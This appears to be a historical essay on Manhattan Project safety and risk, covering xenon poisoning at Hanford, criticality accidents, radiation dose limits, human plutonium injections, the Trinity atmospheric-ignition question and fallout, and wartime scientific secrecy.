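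By the morning of September 29 the physicist John Wheeler had an explanation. Splitting uranium produces, among other things, a radioactive form of iodine. Half of this iodine turns into xenon-135 in about 6.6 hours, and half of the xenon turns into something harmless to the reaction in about 9. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extraordinarily well. As the iodine decayed, xenon built up until it stopped the chain reaction. With the reactor off, the xenon gradually disappeared and the reaction could start again.

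Physicists had considered this kind of poisoning. They used a unit called the barn to measure how readily a nucleus absorbs neutrons, and the highest value then known was about 50,000. Babcock recalls Wheeler calculating that a product of the reaction would cause serious trouble only if its value exceeded about 150,000. The value for xenon-135 was around 3.5 million. The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had run at too low a power to make the effect obvious. Leona Marshall, a physicist at Hanford, says in the museum's *The Control Room* that the pilot reactor had shown signs of a problem, but that nobody could prove a poison was the cause.

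Loading the spare channels with uranium could solve the problem by supplying more neutrons. The physicists predicted that the reactor could reach about 94 megawatts with 1,500 channels loaded and 216 megawatts with all 2,004. They also expected the power to rise further as neutrons destroyed impurities in the reactor. DuPont loaded the remaining channels in stages, and the reactor reached its design power of 250 megawatts in February 1945.

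According to the official predictions, a reactor without the spare channels would still have run on its other 1,500 at 94 megawatts, or 38 percent of its design power. The predictions therefore do not support Rhodes's claim that plutonium production would have stopped until DuPont could design and build new reactors, although the delay would have been serious. The table shows the deliveries that the Army promised Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, reduced to 38 percent.

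| Date in 1945 | Total plutonium promised (kg) | The same at 38 percent (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | 7 | 2.6 |
| July 1 | 13 | 4.9 |
| August 1 | 20 | 7.5 |
| September 1 | 26 | 9.8 |
| October 1 | 40 | 15.0 |

Each plutonium bomb used about 6 kilograms, so the test bomb and the one dropped on Nagasaki together needed about 12. Los Alamos would have that much in late June on the promised schedule, but not until mid-September on the reduced one, about 11 weeks later and a month after Japan surrendered. The real delay might have been shorter, because engineers could also gain power by packing more slugs into each channel and using purer graphite.

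Suppose drilling the extra channels took two weeks and would save 11 weeks if they were needed. Adding them would then save time on average if the chance of needing them was above 18 percent. Nobody had run a reactor at this power before, so a prudent engineer could easily have put the chance higher than that.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the extra channels. Rhodes, using the diary of DuPont's technical director, Crawford Greenewalt, concludes that Greenewalt wanted room for more uranium in case corrosion forced him to use double cans, whose extra aluminum would absorb neutrons. Colleagues celebrated Greenewalt's assistant, George Graves, in a verse for demanding "stuff to spare," but Graves says in the museum's *George Graves's Interview* that there is "some mythology" in the story. He remembers a general safety factor of 10 percent. *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* (Bankoff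 2004) credits another DuPont manager, Hood Worthington, with following the chemical industry's normal practice of adding a third. None of them claims that anyone added the channels because of xenon. The margin worked against a danger its designers had not identified because extra uranium could compensate for almost anything that absorbed neutrons.

The spare uranium also created a hazard. After a long shutdown, when the xenon had decayed, a fully loaded reactor could gain power much faster than its designers had expected. DuPont had installed nine control rods, although calculations called for only about three, and the Manhattan District credits this second margin with keeping the hazard under control.

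Neutrons gradually made the graphite swell, which bent the channels, and by 1946 engineers expected the channels to jam within about two years. That spring the Army put the first reactor on standby so that all three would not wear out together.

### Telling Oak Ridge about criticality

The Army's officers at Oak Ridge knew roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb required and wrongly assumed that smaller amounts were safe. A bare sphere of uranium-235 metal becomes critical at about 50 kilograms. Less than one kilogram can be enough when it is dissolved in water, because hydrogen in the water slows the neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Workers purified the uranium in solution, so they could have set off a chain reaction with a small fraction of the amount the officers thought dangerous. The radiation could have killed people nearby, though the uranium would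 not have exploded like a bomb.

*Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, is the best-known account of the criticality hazard at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos sent the physicist Emilio Segrè to look at the plant, over the Army's objections. He saw men moving a tank of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the enriched material in the same way. They saw no reason not to, since nobody had told them about criticality. Physicists at Los Alamos then worked out safe quantities, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to inspect the storage areas. He found large lots of uranium accumulating too close together. Neutrons pass between containers, so two that are safe alone may be dangerous side by side.

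The Army wanted to give the workers rules without reasons. Feynman thought people could not follow such rules reliably, and he had a point. A list of permitted quantities can't cover every spill, borrowed bucket or leaking roof, and a worker who does not know that water increases the risk will not recognize the danger. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had told Feynman to say, if the officers refused, that "Los Alamos cannot accept the responsibility for the safety of the Oak Ridge plant." The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed to let Feynman explain the reasons to the workers.

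Feynman then taught the engineers how neutrons behave, and they redesigned parts of the plant. On a later visit they showed him blueprints for a new building and assured him that no single stuck valve could cause an accident. He pointed to a symbol, not sure whether it was a valve or a window, and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the lines and found that he had identified a flaw.

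Feynman told these stories in a talk some thirty years later and clearly enjoyed telling them, so the dialogue is probably not exact. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History confirms that he helped Oak Ridge's engineers calculate how to store the material safely. Relaxing secrecy let more people guess the plant's purpose, but they had passed security checks and already worked inside a guarded site. Oak Ridge had no criticality accident during the war. The first in one of its processing plants came in 1958, when uranium solution drained into a drum by mistake and exposed eight workers to radiation.

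Water also caused an accident at Los Alamos, even though the staff there understood the danger. On June 4, 1945, physicists were testing 35.4 kilograms of enriched uranium, in half-inch cubes, inside a tank. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* records that water seeped between the cubes and made the assembly critical. The people nearby survived.

### The Philadelphia explosion

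The project's most serious accident at a pilot plant was chemical, not nuclear. In Philadelphia, the Navy was testing thermal diffusion, which partly separates uranium isotopes by heating one side of a narrow gap and cooling the other. The method cannot produce bomb-grade uranium, but in June 1944 Groves saw that it could supply slightly enriched material to the other plants. He ordered a full-size plant built at Oak Ridge within 90 days. To save time, the contractor built many copies of the Navy's pilot equipment, and the Army sent soldiers to Philadelphia to learn to operate it.

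On September 2, 1944, two engineers, Peter Bragg and Douglas Meigs, were working in the pilot plant with one of these soldiers, Arnold Kramish, when a cylinder holding about 600 pounds of uranium hexafluoride burst. The blast broke nearby steam pipes. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with water to form hydrofluoric acid, so the escaping steam turned the leak into a cloud of acid. Another soldier, John Hoffman, ran into the cloud to pull the men out. Bragg and Meigs died, and Kramish survived with severe burns.

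Investigators blamed the cylinder, which was made of steel with a nickel lining. A single piece of nickel would have resisted the uranium hexafluoride better, but other parts of the war effort had taken the available nickel, and managers accepted the weaker container rather than wait. Secrecy made the consequences worse because the hospital that received the injured had no procedure for treating exposure to the chemical. The project's medical staff wrote one afterward.

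Groves stopped the training in Philadelphia, and the Navy's experts moved to Oak Ridge to teach the operators there. He let the new plant go ahead, and parts of it began running two weeks after the explosion. The Army kept the nature of the accident secret. Kramish helped publicize it decades later, and in 1993 the Navy gave Bragg a posthumous award.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Los Alamos needed to know exactly how much plutonium would become critical under different conditions. Physicists could calculate this only roughly, so they also measured it. They surrounded a ball of plutonium with material that reflected neutrons back into it, adding a little at a time and watching the neutron count rise. The measurement became more accurate as they got closer to criticality.

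Such an experiment has almost no safety margin at its end point. Just past criticality, the reaction grows slowly enough for a person to respond, because a small share of the neutrons appears seconds late. If the assembly goes slightly further, the reaction no longer depends on those late neutrons and can multiply many times over in less than a thousandth of a second, too fast for a person, who takes about a fifth of a second to move a hand.

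Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist, went back to the laboratory after dinner on August 21, 1945, and began stacking bricks of tungsten carbide around a plutonium core. Safety rules forbade him to do this alone, but the only other person in the room was a guard. As Daghlian held the last brick over the stack, his instruments showed that adding it would make the assembly critical. As he pulled the brick back, he dropped it onto the core. He knocked it away, but he had already received a lethal dose of radiation and died 25 days later.

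A committee then reviewed the procedures and required at least two people at each experiment, instruments with audible warnings, and an emergency plan. Designers also started work on machines to bring the parts together by remote control, but scientists continued to do some of these experiments by hand.

On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin, an experienced physicist who had sat with Daghlian in the hospital, was showing colleagues a test on the same core. He lowered a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over it. The procedure called for spacers to keep the two halves of the beryllium shell from closing, but Slotin had removed them and was holding the gap open with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and the people in the room saw a blue flash. Slotin threw the upper half onto the floor. He died nine days later. The seven others in the room survived, although one became seriously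 ill.

The rule against working alone could not have prevented Slotin's accident. It ensured that someone could help, but it also placed more people near the core. Slotin and, before him, Harry Daghlian had each held a heavy reflector above the plutonium, so any slip brought the assembly closer to criticality. A machine that raises the lower part into position is safer, because the part falls away if the machine fails. After Slotin's death, Los Alamos banned assembly by hand, and later experimenters worked from about a quarter of a mile away.

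The war cannot excuse either accident, because Japan had announced its surrender a week before Daghlian's experiment and Slotin's came nine months later. Wartime haste may still have contributed, since the scientists had learned these methods during the war. They had also repeated them many times without harm, and each success could have made removing a spacer seem less dangerous than it was.

### The tolerance dose

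For routine exposure, the project's doctors used the tolerance dose, the amount of radiation that they believed a person could receive every day without injury. The standard came from X-ray departments. In 1925 the physicist Arthur Mutscheller estimated what workers received in well-run departments, where the staff seemed healthy, and proposed that no one should receive more in a month than one-hundredth of the dose that reddened the skin.

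That dose was about 600 roentgens (the unit then used for X-rays), so the limit came to 6 roentgens a month, or 0.2 a day. In 1934 an American committee adopted a more cautious limit of 0.1 a day, which the Manhattan Project also used. Daghlian received about 5,000 times that daily limit in an instant.

The reasoning behind the limit had a gap much like the one in the early Atabrine trials. A few dozen healthy X-ray workers could show that a dose caused no obvious injury within a few years, but not whether it would cause cancer in one worker in a hundred twenty years later. The word "tolerance" implied that some dose was harmless, although geneticists had known since the late 1920s that even small doses might cause mutations. A worker who received 0.1 roentgens on 300 days would absorb about 30 in a year, roughly six times the present American limit for radiation workers. After the war, the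 committee lowered the limit and replaced the term with "permissible dose," which does not imply that the dose is harmless.

Plutonium required a separate limit, because the body retains it for decades. The nearest precedent was radium, which had killed women who swallowed it while painting luminous watch dials. In 1941 a government committee set the limit for radium in the body at 0.1 micrograms, after comparing people who had become ill with others who had not. A microgram of plutonium is far less radioactive than a microgram of radium, so the project's doctors at first allowed 5 micrograms. Animal tests then suggested that plutonium did more damage in bone than the comparison with radium implied, and in 1945 the doctors cut the limit to 1 microgram.

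These limits protected workers but did little for people downwind. To extract the plutonium, Hanford's chemists dissolved used slugs in acid, which released radioactive iodine through the stacks. Storing the slugs longer before dissolving them let more of the iodine decay. But Los Alamos was waiting for the plutonium, and Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army's engineer in charge, attributed the good production figures in the spring of 1945 partly to shorter storage. Later that year Hanford lengthened the storage period from 35 days to 60.

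Half of the main radioactive iodine decays every eight days. About 5 percent remains after 35 days and about 0.6 percent after 60, so waiting only 35 days left nearly nine times as much to escape. Later researchers estimated that Hanford released nearly 700,000 curies of this iodine by the end of 1947. People drank it in milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass, and the government did not tell them until 1986.

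### Injecting patients with plutonium

A limit of 1 microgram was useful only if doctors could tell how much plutonium a worker had in his body. They could measure the tiny amount in his urine, but they did not know what share of the total it was. Animals were an uncertain guide because species excrete plutonium at different rates. So the project's doctors decided to inject known amounts into hospital patients and measure how much they excreted.

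President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments reported in October 1995 that doctors had injected 18 people with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947. Eleven were patients in Rochester, New York, three in Chicago, three in San Francisco and one in Oak Ridge. The first person injected was Ebb Cade, a 53-year-old Black construction worker who had broken several bones in a car accident near Oak Ridge. He received 4.7 micrograms, almost five times the limit that the project soon adopted for its workers. Two patients in Chicago received about 95 micrograms each.

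The doctors intended to choose people who were unlikely to live long, so that any cancer from the plutonium would not have time to develop. They did not always succeed. Albert Stevens, a house painter in San Francisco, was thought to have stomach cancer, but surgeons found only an ulcer, and he lived for another 20 years. Another patient was a four-year-old boy with bone cancer. Nobody has shown that the plutonium made any of the patients ill.

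The committee found that none of the patients could expect any medical benefit, and that doctors had probably not obtained meaningful consent from any of them, except possibly the last. During the war, a doctor could not have fully explained the injection to a patient, because the word "plutonium" was secret, but could have declined to give it. The government revealed the existence of plutonium in August 1945, before 15 of the 18 injections.

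The results did help to protect workers. Wright Langham, a chemist at Los Alamos, used them to derive a formula for the percentage of the plutonium that a person excretes in urine on day *t* after exposure:

*Y* = 0.23 × *t*^(−0.77)

On day 100, a person excretes about 0.007 percent of the original amount. A doctor who finds 70 trillionths of a gram in a worker's urine that day can estimate that the worker took in about 1 microgram. Laboratories used the formula for decades, but because it was based mostly on data from sick people, later researchers doubted how well it applied to healthy workers.

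The advisory committee concluded that officials kept the injections secret after the war to avoid embarrassment and liability rather than to protect national security. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Army in 1947, considered releasing reports on them. That April, one of its officials, Colonel O. G. Haywood, instructed staff to classify as secret documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits."

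The patients and their families were most likely to sue, so the policy worked by keeping them ignorant. Researchers who examined some of the survivors in 1973 still did not tell them about the plutonium. Most of the patients' names became public only in 1993, when Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, published the results of a long investigation. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium.

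## The Trinity test: atmospheric ignition and fallout

The first test of an atomic bomb, code-named Trinity, spread radioactive dust to thousands of people who had never heard of the project. The Army set off the plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert at about 5:30 a.m. on July 16, 1945. Physicists had asked three years earlier whether such a bomb might ignite the whole atmosphere, but they gave serious attention to the dust only in the last weeks before the test.

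### Why only the plutonium bomb had a test

Los Alamos designed two kinds of bomb. In the uranium bomb, a gun fired one piece of uranium-235 into another, bringing together more than enough uranium for an explosive chain reaction. A gun was too slow for plutonium, because plutonium from a reactor gives off stray neutrons. These would start the reaction before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. The plutonium bomb therefore used implosion, in which explosive charges squeezed a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. Slightly uneven pressure could ruin the implosion, so the designers wanted a full test.

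Engineers could check the simpler gun design by firing it with ordinary uranium and measuring criticality in separate experiments. They also had no uranium-235 to spare, since in July 1945 the Army had enough for only one bomb. Ord reports that shortly after the war, officials expected to make six uranium bombs a year, compared with 10 to 12 plutonium bombs. At that rate, a test would have used two months' production. The Army dropped its one uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 without a full test.

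This shortcut was reasonable as far as the explosion was concerned, but the gun design had a narrow safety margin in an accident. A crash could drive the uranium pieces together, or seawater could leak in and make them critical. William Parsons, the Navy officer in charge of the bomb on the flight, had seen bombers crash on takeoff, so he loaded the gun's explosive charge only after the aircraft was in the air.

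### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In July 1942 Oppenheimer held a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, California. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. They discussed using a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released far more energy. Teller asked whether the same heat could also fuse the nitrogen in the air, in which case each patch of burning air might ignite the next.

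Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which means in very hot gas. The energy from each fusion heats the nuclei nearby and makes further fusions more likely. But the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and the gas cools. If *P* is the rate at which fusion produces energy and *L* is the rate at which radiation removes it, the fire can spread only where *P* is greater than *L*. Physicists called the ratio of the two the safety factor:

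*S* = *L* / *P*

At a safety factor of 1.6, hot air loses 1.6 units of energy for every unit it gains, so it cools and the burning stops.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out this calculation in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three made the pessimistic assumption that the target was the physical size of the nucleus, allowing for electrical repulsion at lower energies. Energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* gives their lowest safety factor as about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 million electron volts, or about 116 billion degrees.

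A real explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times below the dangerous temperature, and nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse at that heat. Raising only the nuclei in 1,000 cubic meters of air to the dangerous temperature would take about 29 megatons, the energy of 29 million tons of TNT. That is more than a thousand times the energy of the Trinity bomb, even if none of the energy went anywhere else. In a larger volume of hot air, the escaping X-rays would collide with fast electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy.

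LA-602 dates from August 1946, 13 months after the test, so it is not evidence of what the physicists had worked out beforehand. Bethe made a first estimate in 1942 and found ignition extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said Konopinski's more detailed work had made it "absolutely clear" before Trinity that the atmosphere would not ignite. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943. But Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts." Teller had a reason to make this comparison, because he was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe.

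### Three in a million, or impossible

Oppenheimer took Teller's question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on vacation at a lake in Michigan. Most accounts put this trip in the summer of 1942, though Nautilus dates it to July 1943. Compton later wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview in which he named the risk he would take. He had decided to stop the project if the chance of catastrophe was above three in a million, she reported, and the calculation gave slightly less. (Horgan's version, "one in three million," is a risk nine times smaller and looks like a slip.)

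Bethe denied that any such chance existed, writing in the 1970s that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition was "simply impossible." When the physicist Adrian Kent asked him about the figure through a colleague in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head." In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) agrees that nobody could have derived a probability from LA-602, which compares rates of energy and gives no odds.

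It is less certain whether Compton gave Buck the number. Nautilus notes that many of his quotations in her article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place. Kent replies that Compton, who lived until 1962, could easily have corrected the article and apparently never did. Compton may well have named three in a million as the highest risk he would accept, but it is much less likely that anyone calculated the figure.

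Compton's reported limit of three in a million was loose. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance of killing them all amounts to an expected loss of nearly 7,000 lives, without counting later generations. Kent argues that to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety rules, the risk would have to be below one in a thousand trillion per year. Compton's reported figure is three billion times higher.

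No calculation can easily meet Kent's standard, because the calculation itself may be wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that physicists have overlooked something important, and one chance in a thousand that such an oversight would let the fire spread. The overall risk is then one in a million, even if their equations give zero. Statements from the time left some room for such an error. Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely," according to Time. LA-602 concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen burning to spread, but called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support.

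### Who checked the calculation

The only people known to have checked the calculation before the test were working on the bomb themselves. Bethe said that Compton never saw his figures or Konopinski's, although Compton was a leading expert on the radiation losses that kept the air from igniting. George Gamow, who had worked with Teller to develop the method for calculating fusion rates in stars, would have been an obvious reviewer, but security officers kept him out of the project because he had once held a nominal rank in the Soviet army.

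Ord suggests two checks that the project could have made without outsiders. Its leaders could have assigned a red team to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a second group could have worked through the problem without seeing the first group's answer. Both checks were compatible with secrecy, since a few theorists with clearance could have done the work. Ord also doubts that a handful of scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone else that the checking was good enough. The usual defense, that Germany might have tested a bomb first, was a reason to settle the question quickly, but if the danger was real, an Allied test would have been as fatal as a German one.

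Outsiders could comment only after the war. In March 1946, as the Navy prepared to explode a bomb under the Pacific, Bethe (1946) answered public fears about chain reactions in air and water. That month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied high pressures, wrote to him that the case for running even a slight risk of such a disaster looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He worried chiefly that the public would turn against science if it learned the safety argument was flimsy.

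Measurements came only after Oak Ridge built an accelerator in the early 1950s to collide nitrogen nuclei. For security reasons, officials did not tell Alexander Zucker and the other experimenters why anyone wanted the results. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a fuller analysis and found that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. Igniting even an ocean with 20 times as much deuterium would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

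### Castle Bravo as a test of such calculations

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, and *Experiment in Annihilation*, citing press reports from that April, gives it as 4 to 6.

Its fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, and Ord reports that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands, where people waited two days or more for evacuation. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

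Ord argues that this mistake should lower our confidence in the ignition calculation. The Bravo designers had spent longer on their problem and knew more about fusion, yet they overlooked a reaction. The size of the error is also worrying. If nitrogen fusion had produced three times as much energy as LA-602 assumed, a safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen to about 0.5, and the air at that temperature would have gained energy faster than it lost it.

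The Bravo calculation was different, however, because the team needed a best estimate, which could be too high or too low. They left out lithium-7 because they thought it would be inert. Konopinski and his colleagues needed only to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they deliberately exaggerated the gains. A threefold error in their calculation would have mattered only at temperatures that no bomb has come near.

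Pessimistic assumptions protect against a wrong number more reliably than against a missing reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that LA-602 omitted the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. Weapons tests roughly doubled the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s. This reaction could not have ignited the air, but leaving it out of the report shows that its list of reactions was incomplete. The ignition argument deserved much more trust than the Bravo forecast, though not the complete certainty that Bethe later expressed. At the Trinity test, the flash lasted longer than Conant had expected, and he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

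### A late warning about fallout

When a bomb explodes near the ground, the fireball sucks up soil. Radioactive fission products condense on the dust, which the wind carries away and drops as fallout. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists in Birmingham, warned of windborne radioactivity in 1940, in the memorandum that started Britain's bomb program. Planners at Los Alamos concentrated on blast until the spring of 1945, when two of the laboratory's scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, calculated how much fallout might reach nearby towns. They sent the test's director a warning in June, about a month before the explosion.

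By then the date was hard to move. President Truman was due to meet Stalin and Churchill at the Potsdam conference, which opened on July 17, and he wanted to know whether the bomb worked. Oppenheimer later recalled "incredible pressure" to finish before the meeting. The project's meteorologist preferred a later date because he expected thunderstorms, and rain could bring down a large amount of fallout in one place. Storms arrived on the night of the test, but Groves and Oppenheimer postponed it by only an hour and a half.

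The Army had about 160 soldiers and a fleet of vehicles ready to evacuate people. Its doctors planned to act if residents seemed likely to receive more than about 75 roentgens in two weeks, which is 750 times the daily limit for the project's workers. Nobody warned the residents. Afterward, the Army told newspapers that an ammunition dump had exploded.

Radiation monitors followed the cloud by car and measured roughly 15 to 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about 20 miles northeast of the tower. They thought the canyon was empty, but the next day they found a couple and their grandson living about a mile away. Doctors estimated that the family would receive around 50 roentgens, below the evacuation limit, and left them there, and no one else was evacuated either.

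A plan to evacuate people after measuring the fallout had a basic weakness, because fallout is most intense at the start and its radiation falls to about a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold. The table applies this rule to a person who stays outdoors from three hours after the explosion.

| Time after the explosion | Radiation compared with hour 3 | Share of two-week dose already received |
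|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 44% | 21% |
| 12 hours | 19% | 40% |
| 1 day | 8% | 56% |
| 3 days | 2% | 77% |
| 7 days | 0.8% | 90% |

If the monitors took the canyon reading at hour 3, even the lower figure implies about 137 roentgens in two weeks, well above the limit. Moving the family when soldiers found them a day later would have prevented less than half of the two-week dose. A warning beforehand to stay indoors could have reduced the early exposure at almost no cost.

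Officials stayed silent mainly to preserve secrecy, which was a serious reason before July 16 because a public warning would have drawn attention to the test. After Truman announced the bomb on August 6, they could have told ranchers to stop drinking rainwater from their roofs and milk from their cows, but they did not. The monitors had measured only radiation from outside the body, and nobody checked how much radioactive material people had swallowed or inhaled.

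Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, reported to Groves within a week that the dust had been a potentially serious danger across a band about 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He recommended that any similar test be held at least 150 miles from where people lived. But the government soon wanted a test site closer to its laboratories. At Los Alamos, Reines reopened the question in *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb* to help decide whether tests inside the United States were feasible. Testing began in Nevada in January 1951, less than 100 miles from Las Vegas.

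### Counting the harm and paying for it

The fallout traveled far beyond Warren's band. In the autumn of 1945, Kodak found spots on its film and traced them to packaging from an Indiana mill that had used river water containing fallout. In 2023 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues combined modern reconstructions of the 1945 weather with a model of how particles drift, and estimated that fallout from Trinity reached 46 states, Canada and Mexico within ten days. Most places far from New Mexico received very little.

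In 2020, researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated the harm within New Mexico by reconstructing doses for about 580,000 residents from the surviving measurements and from interviews about what people ate and drank in the 1940s. They concluded that the fallout would cause 210 to 460 extra solid cancers by 2034, excluding thyroid and most skin cancers, on top of about 183,000 that would have occurred anyway. They estimated another 80 to 530 thyroid cancers, or about 4 to 20 percent of all thyroid cancers in that population.

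Cancer records could not confirm the first estimate, because chance alone would typically move a total of 183,000 up or down by about 430, as much as the whole predicted effect. The true number could lie outside the range, because measurements were sparse and the interviews took place some seventy years after the test. Organizations of downwind residents have long argued that official studies understate what happened to their families.

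Congress created a compensation program in 1990 for people who developed certain cancers after living downwind of the Nevada tests, but it excluded people who had lived downwind of Trinity. The program expired in 2024. Congress revived it in July 2025 and included New Mexico for the first time. People who lived in the state for at least a year between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers can receive $100,000, and survivors can claim for those who have died.

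Claimants do not have to prove that fallout caused their illness, which would be impossible for most cancers. The institute estimates that fallout caused at most about one in 400 of the solid cancers other than thyroid and skin cancers, although the share was higher in the counties nearest the test. Because requiring proof would have excluded nearly everyone the test harmed, Congress chose to pay many people whose illnesses probably had other causes. Applicants have until the end of 2027 to file.

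## Atomic secrecy and the slow opening to civilian use

The secrecy that later kept the Army silent about Trinity's fallout began with physicists, before any government asked for it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and feared from the start that it could lead to a bomb. When he learned in New York in January 1939 that German chemists had split uranium, he began asking physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived from Italy, replied "Nuts!" to the request.

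### The physicists stop publishing

The plan nearly worked that spring, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Fermi agreed to go along with the majority, the group at Columbia University asked the *Physical Review* to hold its papers, and leading British physicists promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep the pact, and they had seen a news release that wrongly credited an American laboratory with finding their latest result first. On April 22 they published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look possible. The paper prompted physicists in Germany and Britain to alert their governments.

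By the spring of 1940 Europe was at war, and Szilard had more success approaching physicists one at a time. He had already withheld his own calculations for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs, but he agreed when George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor would make the element later named plutonium.

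Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had proposed a censorship committee in April, and around the beginning of June he started asking journal editors to let a group of physicists read papers on fission before publication. In mid-June two Berkeley physicists published the first step of Turner's process without seeing what it could lead to. Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped settle the argument in favor of secrecy. Within weeks Breit's committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission, though no law gave it that power. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account released in 1945, calls the arrangement "very successful."

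### Graphite and the German reactor

The best-known argument that this silence mattered concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The candidates were graphite, which industry made by the ton, and heavy water, which was very scarce. German physicists gave up on graphite after Walther Bothe measured its absorption in January 1941, and they never obtained enough heavy water. Weart suggests that Fermi's unpublished absorption figure for graphite could have redirected their work and conceivably changed the course of the war.

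Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, where they recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. The table gives absorption in thousandths of a barn, so a lower number means a better moderator.

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
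| Graphite from unusually pure Pennsylvania coke (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| The same coke, purified further for the first reactor (AGOT) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940); 7.5 (Bothe, 1941) | 3.2 |

A German theorist had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible if the figure was above 7.8, so even the corrected figure for Siemens graphite left almost no margin. The main problem was boron, an impurity that strongly absorbs neutrons. Bothe missed it, but Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, found it a few months later. When the German Army reviewed the program in February 1942, its experts knew about the boron and rejected graphite anyway, because they thought nobody could make it much purer. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, and those imports had stopped in January 1940.

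Publishing Fermi's figure might have encouraged the Germans to keep looking for better coke, though it would not have given them any. An American manufacturer also told Szilard in 1941 that removing the boron was not worth the research, but the physicists persisted until they found the Pennsylvania coke. Fermi's low figure had helped them argue for government money in 1940, although Park and colleagues think the figure resulted from an error in his method. But Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had already predicted the same value, and Germany did not have enough coke even for its steel mills, so the silence about graphite probably did little to hold Germany back.

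Withholding Turner's paper had a stronger effect, but on the Soviet Union rather than Germany. German physicists worked out the plutonium route for themselves in July 1940, according to Ord. The Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies. However, Soviet physicists noticed that prominent Americans had stopped publishing and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

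General Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how OSRD applied it mainly to research and the Army then extended it to nearly everything. Officers divided blueprints so that nobody could infer a plant's purpose from one set. They had suppliers make parts in one place and assemble them in another. They gave workers at the electromagnetic plant a plausible but false account of what it made. A 1943 agreement between the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos named the people who could exchange information and listed the subjects they could not discuss.

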